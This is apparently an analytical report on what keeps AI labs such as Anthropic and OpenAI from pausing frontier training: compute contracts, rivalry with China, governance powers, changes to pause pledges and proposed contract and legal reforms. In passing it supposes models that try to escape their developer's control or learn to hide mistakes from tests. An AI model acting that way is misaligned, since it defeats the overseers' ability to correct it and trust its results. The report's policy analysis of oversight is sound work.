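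In that second case, dependence on suppliers makes the competition more dangerous, because a lab can't survive in second place and so has more to fear from losing. Funding that depends on growth has a similar effect. If there were no compute bill but suppliers promised an extra $50 billion to the winner alone, the lab that came second would lose out on about 87 per cent of the prize. A would then do about 4.6 months of safety work instead of five.

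In a six-week pause, Anthropic would be closer to the first case, because its reserves after the listing could cover about three years of payments at the current rate. It would be closer to the second case in a slowdown that left it without competitive models for several years. It is unclear which case fits OpenAI, because its reserves and contract terms are not public.

The model leaves out a lot, including the fact that labs keep selling AI models after a rival releases a better one, so a lab that comes second may lose less than it does in the example. It also leaves out that safety work can make a product more attractive. Zuckerberg argues that people will not want agents that don't do what they ask, and that any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. If he is right, competition gives labs a reason to do some safety work, at least on faults that customers notice. It gives them less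 reason to look for dangers that might appear only in future models.

### China

The US government and the labs both give competition with China as a reason not to stop. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

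Competition with China explains the labs' refusal to stop for years better than it explains why their pauses in 2026 were so short. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is about six or seven months behind American AI. A six-week delay would use up less than a quarter of that lead, even if Chinese labs did not slow down.

Chinese labs might not keep progressing as quickly if American labs slowed down, because they learn from American work. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without doing so, and that holding back American models for an extra six months would deprive Chinese labs of about six months of recent models to learn from. Cutting the compute available to American labs would reduce their lead further, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

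Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this will become more valuable as AI systems do more of the research. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the US can't. If five American companies split nine units of compute equally, each would have 1.8, against one for a pooled Chinese project. The American advantage would shrink considerably but not disappear. It could disappear if export controls on chips failed, which is another objection Parrack discusses.

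If these estimates are roughly right, the labs could pause for much longer than six weeks without China taking the lead. Fear of China might still influence them, since they act on what they believe and what the government will tolerate. But an American lab that pauses alone gives its American rivals an advantage much sooner than it gives China one.

### Revenue, staff and shareholders

A lab with no debts to its suppliers would still want revenue. This motive is hard to separate from dependence on suppliers, because the same sales provide profit and pay for compute. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the enormous cost of training leads labs to release a stream of slightly better models, along with frightening announcements about what AI can do. They add that no lab has a lasting technical advantage that would let it stop racing. In their account, the cost of compute and competition between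 labs reinforce each other.

Some commentators think a pause could serve commercial aims. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several cynical explanations for the August slowdown: the labs wanted to keep smaller competitors out, cut spending before going public, or cope with a shortage of compute. He also takes seriously the possibility that they were afraid of what they had built.

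Saving money does not explain a pause at Anthropic well, because Anthropic owes most of its suppliers a minimum payment whether or not it pauses. It might explain a pause at OpenAI if OpenAI's contracts are more flexible. A shortage of compute is a more plausible explanation, since OpenAI was turning away subscribers in September. But OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run in August, and a company that paused only to free capacity would probably have waited for the shortage to ease before restarting.

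Employees who own shares in a lab gain if it grows, so they may resist a long pause. In 2023, OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back partly because a planned share sale was under threat. In 2026, however, some staff pushed for more caution. Siddiqui links OpenAI's greater caution to resignations and to warnings from former researchers, and Siegler notes that employees of the leading labs had called for a slower pace. It is hard to say which group had more influence, but the resignations at least gave managers a reason to pause.

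Whether a company is publicly listed fits the differences between companies about as well as its dependence on suppliers does. Google, Meta and SpaceX are listed on the stock market, and none publicly slowed its training for safety. OpenAI was private throughout the year, and Anthropic was still private when it decided to delay pretraining. Shareholders who can sell at any moment may make managers less willing to announce a delay. Anthropic confirmed its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, but one announcement so soon after a listing is little evidence of how it will act after several years as a public company. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares when it chose the delay, and Alberto notes that some readers dismissed Amodei's first essay as marketing for the sale.

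### Does having several suppliers help?

Buying compute from several companies makes a lab less dependent on any one of them. A lab that rents all its compute from one supplier may have to stop work if that supplier refuses to extend the contract. If it rents equal amounts from five and one refuses, it loses a fifth of its capacity and can ask the other four for more. A supplier that wanted to punish the lab for pausing would therefore have less power over it.

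A lab with several suppliers still owes all of them during a pause, even if no single supplier is dominant. If it signs five contracts for $20 billion each, it owes $100 billion in total. OpenAI's commitments followed this pattern, growing past $1 trillion after Microsoft's exclusivity ended. OpenAI wanted much more compute than any single company could have supplied, so the end of exclusivity made the increase possible but did not necessarily cause it.

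A lab with several contracts can also depend on one technology more than it appears to. Broadcom's leases make up about 18 per cent of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments, and the minimum commitment to Google makes up about 13 per cent. Both provide Google's TPUs, so about 31 per cent of the total is for one family of chips. If Google fell out with Anthropic, the lab might find it harder to expand under either arrangement.

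A lab with many suppliers may also find it harder to postpone payments during a long pause. A single supplier that depended on the lab's survival might agree to wait, because it would lose more if the lab went bankrupt. With five suppliers, each would prefer that the other four wait. Companies that owe money to many lenders often face the same problem, and they usually need a formal agreement among the lenders to solve it.

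The suppliers may care less about a pause at one lab than you would expect from their contracts. Siegler reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have both said publicly that they are comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier. He thinks the two companies mainly want to direct customers to whichever model suits them. But both are still trying to build advanced models of their own, so they may be less comfortable with this than they say.

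### Where researchers place the emphasis

Some critics of large technology companies treat dependence as central. In *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* (2023), written just after Altman returned to OpenAI, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that nearly every AI start-up and research lab relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power and access to customers. Their main concern was the concentration of power in these companies, and they did not test whether dependence makes labs less likely to pause. Belfield also considers the suppliers important, but mostly because governments can focus regulation on a few companies and their partner labs.

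Most writing on pauses in 2026 concentrates on rivals and governments rather than suppliers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi attributes much of the danger to racing and argues that large technology companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement.

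A slowdown of that length would make supplier contracts much more important than they were in 2026. Many of Anthropic's largest commitments run into the 2030s, and an agreement between governments to slow down would not by itself cancel them. The labs would no longer have to fear losing their lead, but they would still need enough revenue from their existing models to pay for the compute.

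## Who inside a lab can order a pause, and what has the lab promised?

Anthropic's chief executive can order a pause on his own, and a majority of the board can order one over his objection. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit parent can block the release of a model. Neither lab has made an unconditional promise to use these powers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and its policy no longer includes its 2023 promise to keep its finances ready for a pause.

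### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. The policy sets conditions only for going ahead, so Amodei can postpone a training run without anyone's consent.

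The board can instruct Amodei or replace him. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission, chooses most of the directors and can remove them, because it holds a special share with those powers. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security and no financial interest in the company.

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If it wanted a pause and he refused, it would have to replace directors until most of the board agreed, and the board would then have to overrule him. The trust has been slow to use its power over the board. It was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's website listed only four directors in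 May 2025.

Anthropic's seven co-founders control a different special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven can decide how to cast its votes. Financial Express reports that each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the votes through ordinary shares, so the seven together have about 61 per cent.

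According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can also overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees vote on such matters through another class of share, which Anthropic allots mostly in proportion to the shares each has pledged to charity. So if the trust imposed a pause that both the founders and employees opposed, they could probably reverse it.

| Person or group | Power over a pause | Who can overrule them |
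|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can order or end one | The board |
| Board | Can instruct or replace the chief executive | The trust, by replacing most of the directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can replace most of the directors and must approve some risk reports | The founders and employees together |
| Seven founders | Elect the other directors | Nobody, on ordinary shareholder votes |
| Public shareholders | Can vote, but cannot outvote the founders | The founders |
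| Suppliers with non-voting shares | None on ordinary matters | Not applicable |

The trust can also delay a model more directly. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If a decision to go ahead depends largely on the argument that rivals' models create similar dangers anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Since April, the trust can also request an outside review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

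These powers have limits. Anthropic's managers write the report, so they largely decide how much weight the comparison with rivals gets. The board can also change the whole policy without the trust's agreement, though it must consult the trust first. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special share has lapsed, its directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This would slow an outside investor trying to gain control of the board, but it could also delay shareholders who wanted more caution.

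### Who would lose money in a pause at Anthropic

The people with the most power over a pause at Anthropic also own a great deal of its stock. After the listing, each founder held about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offering price of $83. If a pause reduced the share price by a tenth, each would lose about $2 billion on paper.

This probably overstates the effect on the founders' decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, so most of the loss would fall on the causes they support. Each founder also sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing, for roughly $280 million, and would remain very rich whatever a pause did to the share price.

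The trustees have no such stake, and outside directors have small ones. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director and co-founder of Netflix, held 9,410 shares, worth about $0.8 million at the offering price. A charitable fund he established also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, sit on the board's safety and risk committee. Before the listing, Liddell proposed to buy $3 million of shares.

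None of these directors works for a supplier, and the suppliers' shares give them no say in electing the board. The founders have a financial reason to listen to suppliers, because a compute shortage would reduce the value of their own shares. But they would have that reason even if no supplier had invested in Anthropic.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change and obtained several safety commitments before allowing it.

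Under those commitments, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time of the restructuring. He sat on the foundation's board and could attend the company board's meetings as a non-member.

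The committee's power over training is less clear. The only thing the published commitments expressly allow it to halt is a release. But it also oversees development, so it could presumably delay a training run by demanding a safeguard that takes weeks to build. To stop all training at the company, the foundation might have to act through the directors it appoints.

The foundation was not very independent of the company at first. Every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Delaware's attorney general required OpenAI to have, within a year, at least two foundation directors who did not sit on the company's board.

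The foundation also has far more to lose from a pause than Anthropic's trust does. It received about 26 per cent of OpenAI, worth around $130 billion at the 2025 valuation, and the right to more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. It funds its charitable work from this wealth. If a pause reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation's stake would lose about $13 billion. Altman reportedly received no shares in the restructuring.

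Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board, but one director in 2025, Adebayo Ogunlesi, had business ties to suppliers. He runs Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that buys data centres in a partnership that includes Microsoft and Nvidia. A long slowdown could reduce the value of such investments, but there is no evidence that this has influenced his decisions at OpenAI.

Formal control may not be enough to sustain an unpopular decision. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits in 2023, yet they reversed Altman's dismissal within days. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalls telling worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at his company. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken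 with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could happen there too.

Israel may be right that a sudden crisis is less likely at Anthropic, because the trust has to work through the board. For the same reason, the trust would need longer to impose a pause that managers opposed.

### What directors may weigh against profit

Both labs are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

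Suppose Anthropic's directors consider a six-month halt to training that would cost shareholders $20 billion but might prevent a serious accident. They may lawfully order the halt if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a choice that a person of sound judgement could approve. Owning shares is not by itself a conflict. They can also openly put the public first. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company could probably order the same halt, since courts rarely overrule business decisions, but they would have to justify it as good for shareholders in the long run.

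A court would apply the same lenient test to directors who decided to continue because the halt would do too little good to justify the cost. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, so a person harmed by a model could not bring this kind of case without owning shares. At a listed company, the shareholders suing need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, about 24,000 Anthropic shares would be enough.

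Under OpenAI's 2025 commitments, its directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide a safety or security question, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. They could not, for example, lawfully reject a pause to protect the value of Microsoft's stake. A large compute bill could still affect their decision, because a company that defaulted on its contracts might be unable to pursue its mission.

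### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safeguards fell behind, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training".

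The financial promise also covered a long delay between training a model and releasing it. During a pause, Anthropic planned to work on the missing safeguards while continuing to sell its partners access to existing models. Anthropic therefore recognised in 2023 that a pause could be a financial problem, but it set no minimum cash reserve, did not specify how long a pause it should be able to afford, and did not rule out any type of contract.

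Anthropic appears to have dropped the sentence about finances when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. The new version instead required internal procedures for pausing training, and exercises to test them. Anthropic kept the main pledge, and in May 2025 it still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable.

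| Version | When Anthropic had to pause | How it had to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | If its safeguards fell behind its models | Manage plans and finances to support a pause |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | If it lacked the required safeguards | Write and practise procedures for a pause |
| February 2026 | In two situations that depend on competitors | No commitment on finances |
| April to July 2026 | The same two situations, with a statement that it may pause in others | No commitment on finances |

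Under the July 2026 version, the two situations arise only with a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has doubled the rate of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier sounds close to the second condition, but it does not settle whether Anthropic has met it, because the company compares progress with what it would expect without much help from AI.

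Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one but cannot yet make a strong argument that the danger is under control. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safeguards, and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker.

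Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies if it is in a close race with a careless rival. In the race model discussed earlier, close races were the most dangerous, so the commitments don't apply in the situation where they might be needed most.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answer

Anthropic said it made the change because, if one lab stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. It conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

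In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite said that the old promise was never as firm as many people believed. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might withdraw key commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had tied itself to the mast, like Ulysses, who did so to hear the sirens without steering towards them. One critic cited in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says employees described the policy to him in those terms more than a dozen times.

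Anthropic's argument is strongest for dangers that arise from the industry as a whole. If ten labs sell models that help criminals equally well, a pause by one may do little to stop the criminals. The argument is weaker when the danger is in the lab's own model. If Anthropic found that an unreleased model was trying to escape the company's control, halting work on that model would reduce the danger whatever OpenAI did. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even when the policy doesn't require one.

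Critics reply that a promise is of little use if a company can withdraw it when it becomes expensive. Obsolete made this complaint in 2025 about a smaller commitment. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including specific warning signs to test for, by the time a model reached the third. It later dropped that commitment and released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without publishing those warning signs. Anthropic replied that it cannot change the policy whenever it likes, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose a change and the board must approve it. But these are mostly the people the policy is supposed to restrain.

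The criticism grew as the listing approached. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an October 2026 exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin cited the end of the unilateral pledge and about $500 billion of compute deals as reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei responded by listing choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos.

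On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that two Nobel laureates, the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, were among those who signed it. The signatories questioned the removal of the pause pledge, among other things.

Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic updated the policy again in August 2026. The update apparently did not restore the pledge, since in the autumn critics were still objecting to its removal.

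After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed pretraining later that year, apparently without being obliged to. But Amodei chose this delay himself, and a pledge matters most when managers would rather continue. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's managers have ever wanted to go ahead and held back only because of the policy.

Anthropic's policy no longer requires the company to be able to afford a pause. Dropping that promise has probably made little difference to its ability to pause so far, because its reserves would cover its bills for a long time. The change could matter more when the company signs new contracts. The Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts for consistency with the policy. If the policy still included the promise, the officer could ask whether Anthropic could afford a pause after signing a five-year lease on chips. Under the current policy,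 the lease could pass the review even if it made a long pause unaffordable.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's oldest promise to stop is in its 2018 charter. If another safety-conscious project came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. This would typically apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. According to TIME, Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, wrote most of the charter.

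OpenAI made that promise before it had any large compute contracts. If it stopped competing today, it might still owe its suppliers for years of capacity, unless it could transfer the contracts to the project it was helping.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI rated the danger a model posed with safeguards in place as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the rating was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if the rating was high or lower. Management made these decisions, but the board could reverse them.

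In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to two. A model at the High level, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level, which could create new routes to severe harm, also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

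This was a promise to pause training, but only for the most dangerous category. OpenAI also added a clause that let it relax its own requirements if another lab released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change publicly and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar clause.

Neither version of the framework contained a financial promise like the one Anthropic made in 2023. If OpenAI decided to halt development, the halt could therefore conflict with a take-or-pay contract it had signed without considering that it might need to stop.

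OpenAI wrote that it paused in August 2026 because developing and testing more capable models inside the company was becoming riskier, and because it wanted time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security. Because these risks can arise before a model is finished, the safety case OpenAI now requires before some training runs may guard against them better than a rule based mainly on release.

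### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors that it might put safety ahead of their returns. According to NDTV Profit, the company said in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. The Straits Times quotes a stronger warning that decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

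Anthropic also told investors that safety measures could slow its gains against competitors. Safety research uses compute and specialised staff, and the company said the financial return was uncertain. But it said it expected the market to reward reliable, secure AI.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of Anthropic's duty to the public. The size of the offering suggests the duty did not deter many of them, although they may have expected Anthropic to keep growing quickly. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety.

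If Anthropic's directors ordered a long pause and shareholders sued, the warnings would help the directors, because people who had bought shares could not easily claim that the company had hidden the possibility of a long pause. The warnings do not oblige the directors to order one.

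## What changes to contracts and law would make a pause easier?

A lab that wants to be able to pause can keep enough cash to pay its bills during a pause, without needing anyone else's consent. It can also ask for more flexible terms when it next buys compute. A law that slowed every lab would help more, because competitors would have to wait too, but the lab would probably still owe its suppliers the same amount.

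Of the four contract terms in the table, only short notice has a public example. The other three are inferences from how the existing contracts work, and no lab or supplier is known to have proposed them.

| Contract term | Who would bear the cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend payment during a safety pause | The supplier or its lenders at first, then the lab through a higher price | Hypothetical |
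| Resell unused capacity | The lab, if it resells at a loss; the supplier, if the lab undercuts it | Hypothetical; existing resale rights are not public |
| Shorter notice | The supplier, which has to find another customer | Exists in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX |
| Leave safety delays out of revenue conditions | The investor, which waits longer for the results it was promised | Hypothetical |

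### A right to suspend payment

A contract clause could let a lab that halted training for safety return the idle machines and stop paying for them until it resumed. Suppose a lab rents a training cluster for $200 million a week. Its engineers find that the model they are training has learned to hide its mistakes from tests, and they stop the run. An outside evaluator confirms the reason, and the lab returns the cluster for six weeks while it fixes the problem, saving $1.2 billion. If the supplier rents the cluster to other customers at half the usual price during those weeks, it loses $600 million.

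The supplier would charge for this risk in advance. If it expected a one in five chance of such a pause each year, its average loss would be $120 million a year, so it would need to add a little over 1 per cent to the annual rent of $10.4 billion. Without the clause, and with no other use for the chips, the lab would waste an average of $240 million a year. The clause saves money only because the supplier can find other customers. If it couldn't, a fair price would be $240 million a year, and the lab would gain only more predictable costs. A lab that could use the chips to serve its own customers would have little reason to buy the clause.

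A lab could also abuse a suspension clause. If sales were falling, it could describe a cost cut as a safety measure and return machines it no longer wanted. It could declare a pause between two training runs, when the cluster would have been idle anyway. To prevent this, the supplier could limit suspensions to six weeks a year, require the evaluator's confirmation, and forbid the lab to rent replacement machines elsewhere. But strict conditions would exclude some genuine pauses. Anthropic's pretraining delay in November did not follow an incident, so a clause that required proof of one would not have covered it.

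Lenders that rely on the rent are probably the biggest obstacle, but they already deal with a similar risk. Clifford Chance explains that a customer may have the right to withhold payment when the service is poor, so lenders monitor performance closely and ask for guarantees. Lenders could treat a safety suspension the same way.

Clifford Chance also warns that a contract is much harder to make acceptable to lenders after it is signed, and says that these deals are too new to have standard terms. A lab therefore has its best chance of getting a pause clause when it negotiates a new contract or expands an old one. Anthropic expanded several in 2026, but it is not publicly known whether it asked for such a clause in return.

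### Resale, notice and revenue conditions

A lab that could sublet its idle chips would not need the supplier to take them back. In the earlier estimate, a six-week halt would waste about $0.8 billion of Anthropic's compute if the company reused three quarters of the idle chips. Subletting the remaining quarter at half price would reduce the waste to $0.4 billion.

If a lab sublets its computing capacity during a pause, the most likely tenant is another AI developer, which might use the machines to train the kind of model the lab had just stopped training. The contract could restrict subtenants to inference, but then fewer companies would be interested. Suppliers would also dislike competing with a customer that had bought capacity from them at a steep discount.

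The right to cancel at short notice helps only with long pauses. If Anthropic gave SpaceX the required 90 days' notice on the first day of a six-week pause, it would resume training with about seven weeks of service left and then lose the capacity. With 14 days' notice, it would save four weeks of fees, or about $1.15 billion at the original rate of $1.25 billion a month, but it would still have to find new machines afterwards. Few suppliers could offer such terms. SpaceX can use the machines itself. According to its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), it was training its Grok 5 model in one of the same data centres. A supplier that has borrowed to build for one customer usually has no such alternative.

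The fourth change would exempt safety delays from the conditions on funding that depends on a lab's results. The terms of the Broadcom notes, for example, get worse if Anthropic misses its revenue conditions. To apply an exemption, the two companies would have to agree how much revenue a delay had cost, which is hard to measure.

A simpler rule would be to move the deadline, so that a lab that paused for six weeks would get six more weeks to reach its target. The same rule could apply to Amazon's financing for Anthropic, which Mint's *Explained* describes as up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments tied to computing capacity. Mint lists this separately from Amazon's option to invest a further $20 billion, which suggests they are separate sums.

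### Cash reserves

In 2023 Anthropic promised to keep its finances ready for a pause, but it did not set an amount to hold in reserve. Its board could make the promise firmer by requiring a cash reserve equal to six months of committed payments. At the rate for the year to September 2027, that would be about $35 billion, which Anthropic could easily afford with the $146.6 billion of liquidity it reported before its listing. The reserve would have to rise to about $52 billion once its largest contracts reached their estimated average of $103 billion a year.

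The lab bears the whole cost of a reserve, because it could have used the money to repay debt or buy compute. thezvi puts the interest rate on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5 per cent. If the company earned 4 per cent on its reserve, holding $35 billion would cost it about $1.6 billion a year.

A reserve covers a lab's bills but does not bring back customers who leave during a long pause. The board could also abolish the rule if it wanted the money for something else. Anthropic could make that harder by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to spend the reserve on anything but a pause, although the company is not known to have considered this.

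### Would a government order excuse payment?

If a government ordered a lab to halt training, the lab might still have to pay its bills. Two kinds of contract term could affect this. A force majeure clause excuses a party from a duty it cannot carry out because of an event outside its control, such as a war or a government order. A change-of-law clause sets out what happens when a new law makes a contract illegal or more expensive. It may require the parties to renegotiate or share the extra cost, or allow one of them to leave. Published accounts of Anthropic's contracts concentrate on breach and missed delivery, so it is unclear whether the contracts contain either clause.

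The lab's main duty is to pay, and an order to stop training doesn't prevent it from paying. Many commercial contracts rule out force majeure as an excuse for not paying. Equipment leases often go further, with a "hell or high water" clause that requires the customer to pay whatever happens.

American courts faced a similar question when governments closed businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *The Gap v. Ponte Gadea* (2021), a federal court in New York ruled that the clothing company Gap still owed rent on a shop it had closed. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), a bankruptcy court in Illinois excused a restaurant from part of its rent because its lease listed government orders as force majeure and the state had banned indoor dining. The restaurant still had to pay about a quarter of the rent because it could use its kitchen for takeaway meals.

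If a court treated a lab like that restaurant, it might excuse the part of the bill that covers training. Anthropic would owe about $17 billion over a 90-day order, at the rate for the coming year. If 40 per cent of its capacity had been training models, it could save up to $7 billion. But its suppliers would reply that the order had not made the chips useless, because Anthropic could still use them to serve customers. If customers were waiting for capacity, this argument would be strong and the lab might save nothing.

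An order aimed at one lab could be a weaker excuse than a rule for the whole industry. If an agency blocked a model because the lab had failed a safety test, the supplier could argue that the lab had caused the order. It could also argue that the lab should have planned for such a law, because it was publicly asking for one when it signed the contract. A voluntary pause would almost certainly not count as force majeure, because the lab chose it.

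Congress could suspend a lab's minimum payments during a government-ordered pause, or let the lab use the missed computing time at the end of the contract. Summaries of Amodei's proposals include neither measure. Either one would shift the loss to suppliers and lenders who had not charged for the risk, and they might sue for compensation. A state that passed such a law would face another obstacle, because the US Constitution restricts state laws that interfere with existing contracts.

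### What Amodei and OpenAI have proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want governments to help set the pace of development. OpenAI writes in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that the decision "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators even if other labs do not, but thinks other measures to slow development have to apply across the industry.

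Amodei's essay of 30 November set out five principles for a US law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, summarises the first two in some detail, and news reports give the other three.

| Principle | What a lab would have to do | Likely effect on its compute |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, and disclose serious incidents | A run could start late |
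| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by agencies or licensed companies; the government could block training, internal use or release | A block on training could idle the chips for that run |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access similar to an employee's | Little |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor | Little, because research can continue with older models |
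| Capability thresholds | Stop training or deploying a model that reaches a set capability without matching improvements in safety | A run could stop partway |

An agency could extend the 60-to-90-day wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Because the wait restricts what a lab does with one model, it would leave much less compute unused than a ban on training would. It would mainly slow the lab's research, and its rivals would be slowed in the same way.

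Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also supported capability thresholds that all labs would share. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the American law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate. The lab would then have to show that it met agreed alignment standards before going further. The leading lab would reach each threshold first and might have to stop while its rivals caught up, but they could not overtake it without meeting the same standards.

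Anthropic had already called for binding rules in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that laws requiring labs only to publish their safety practices are no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposed rules would cover developers that train models above a certain amount of compute and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules would therefore cover OpenAI even though it is not a listed company.

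Critics disagree about whether the November plan is too weak or too strong. thezvi doubts that risk reports and tests will constrain labs much, because a lab could write one document for the regulator and follow another. He notes that Anthropic already has a compliance framework for California's AI law alongside its own policy. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI instead, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could shut it down.

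Verification is another difficulty. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. This objection is strongest against an agreement with China. Inside the US, an evaluator with access to a lab's records could check much more.

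AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule that suits labs with large fixed bills. The government would require each lab to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. During a temporary pause, the share for outside customers would rise to 100 per cent. The lab would still have to pay its suppliers, but it would keep earning money from most of its chips.

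In the first half of 2026 Anthropic used at most 34 per cent of its compute to serve paying and free users. To reach 70 per cent, it would have to move at least another 36 per cent of its compute to serving them. That compute costs about $25 billion a year at the rate for the coming year. If every lab did this at once, the price of using AI would probably fall sharply, and the labs would earn less from each chip.

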